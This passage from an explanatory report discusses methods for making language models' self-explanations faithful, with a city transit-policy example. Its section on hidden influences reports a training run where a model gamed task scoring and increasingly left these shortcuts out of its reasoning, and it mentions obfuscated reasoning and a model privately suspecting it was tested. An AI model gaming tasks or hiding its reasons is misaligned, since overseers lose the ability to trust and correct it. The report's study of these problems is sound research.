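| Note in the developer's instructions | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The improvement on new kinds of information shrank when the wording changed, to 0.04 for metadata and 0.08 for claimed expertise. Narrow training could also do harm. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of tools. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to report either the user's influence or none.

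The researchers also gave models two conflicting sources, such as a user suggesting one answer and a web search returning another. Training raised the scores of three models from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. The trained models scored 0.86–0.88 on the same set of questions with a single suggestion. The two Qwen models had particular trouble when the influence came from another AI's answer, naming that source in only 8% to 9% of such cases.

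Handling conflicting sources is a small step towards weighing considerations, but the model only had to report which source its answer came from. When several considerations favour the same option, as in most policy choices, removing one at a time would give misleading training labels. Under Process 2, the city could remove any one of traffic reduction, affordability, speed or public support, and bus lanes would still win. Only removing fairness would change the result, because bus lanes would then tie with parking fees and the congestion charge. A model trained on these results would learn to report that it had relied on fairness alone, even though all five criteria had equal weight.

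Training on the weights themselves, as Plunkett and colleagues did with five attributes, avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues also describe a method by Cheah and colleagues that rewards a model for identifying the factors that affect its decisions. When Zhou and colleagues tried a simplified version of that reward, Qwen3-8B stayed at chance, but they omitted parts of the original method and draw no conclusion about it.

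### Training on one-word explanations

Another way to get training material is to measure which words in a text affect the answer. For *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out each word of a sentence in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. In "I hate waking up early", for example, "hate" might have the largest effect on a negative rating. The researchers treated the most influential word as the right explanation and trained two older open models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such cases.

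The models learned to explain themselves in one of three ways: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer would change. An explanation passed if making the corresponding edit did change the answer. For the larger model, on whether short messages were positive or negative, the pass rates were:

| Type of explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
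| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace it | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training the model on correct classifications, without explanations, lowered two of these rates and barely changed the other. Doi and colleagues also found that practice with one type of explanation helped with the others, and that some gains remained when the models could name several words. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model's pass rate for replacing a word fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

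A low pass rate does not mean most of the explanations were false, because often no single word can change the answer, however much it contributed. Even the explanations the researchers built for training passed only about a third of the time when they named or blanked out a word. None of the three classification tasks involved weighing options.

Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, argues for training models to explain themselves but points out that a model trained on easy examples could learn to name obvious words without learning anything about how it produces its answers. In "Paris is the capital of", for example, anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the". Training cases for policy explanations should therefore include many where the deciding criterion is not the one people would expect.

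Li also notes that training can change the behaviour that the explanations describe, which makes the labels out of date. This happened to some extent in the study of outside information. Wrong suggestions turned 51% of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's correct answers into wrong ones before training, and 40% afterwards. The researchers therefore repeated the reruns on the trained models before scoring them.

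Training can also aim to change how a model decides. Li proposes training models to make their decisions match their explanations, as well as their explanations match their decisions, which would push them towards methods they can describe. A policy model might then actually use the five weights and cut-off that it had previously only reported. It is an open question whether such a model would still decide as well.

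### When training hides an influence

Training can teach a model to stop mentioning things it still does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means gaming the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

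*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words about shortcuts appeared 61% less often in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, such words stayed about as common as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

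If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer of a policy model could make the same mistake by penalising the model for writing that a district's wealth affected a recommendation. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring wealth or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it may be easier to learn. Training that compares the explanation with reruns is safer, because an omission then counts as an error. But Zhou and colleagues warn that someone could use the same reruns to train a model to conceal what influenced it.

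Leaving the reasoning out of the training may not fully protect it. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, models penalised for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. In the study of outside information, the model's reasoning sometimes included a draft of its last line. After training, the last line contradicted the draft in 26% of those responses, up from 2%, though the last line was more accurate on average.

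### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also check an explanation against the numbers inside the network. They have found it hard to work out everything those numbers do, so some now train a model to describe them in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model they want to study:

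1. They record the numbers that the original model computes at one point in a text.
2. The first copy turns those numbers into a written description.
3. The second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt numbers get closer to the originals.

A description that leaves out too much makes the numbers hard to rebuild, so the training favours informative descriptions, but it does not directly reward true ones. For example, the two copies could come to use a phrase to mean something other than its ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, researchers used the descriptions to find that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and they confirmed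 this with other methods.

The city could use such descriptions to look for reasons that its model left out of its explanation. Suppose the model writes that it rejected the congestion charge because of cost, but the descriptions of its internal numbers keep mentioning angry residents. That would be a good reason to investigate, but not proof that the explanation is false, because a network can represent a fact without using it. To test whether the model used it, the city would have to change the numbers and see whether the recommendation changed, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender in hiring.

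A description that agrees with the explanation is only limited evidence that the explanation is faithful. The copy that writes the descriptions started out as the same model, so both may cite a reason because it sounds sensible. Rerunning the model with different public support is a more independent check.

Other tools look for individual concepts in the network's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for an improved version of one such tool, which more reliably finds the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. This could help if a model silently works out that a metro line doesn't qualify for a national grant, then rates it as unaffordable. But finding the concept "unpopular" would not reveal whether the model gave public support a weight of 0.1 or a cut-off of 5.

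In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on these methods at Anthropic, reports that the team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Translation into text works well enough for Anthropic to use tools based on it to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which increases the need for such tools.

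The hiring experiments come closer to a multi-criteria judgement than the rest of this work, but they were not designed to recover the weights of all the qualities in a résumé. Researchers could test the translations more directly on a model with random weights and a random noise limit, as suggested earlier for Macbeth's condos. They could check whether the descriptions mention noise when the limit rules out a condo, and whether the descriptions still mention it when the condo loses on price instead.
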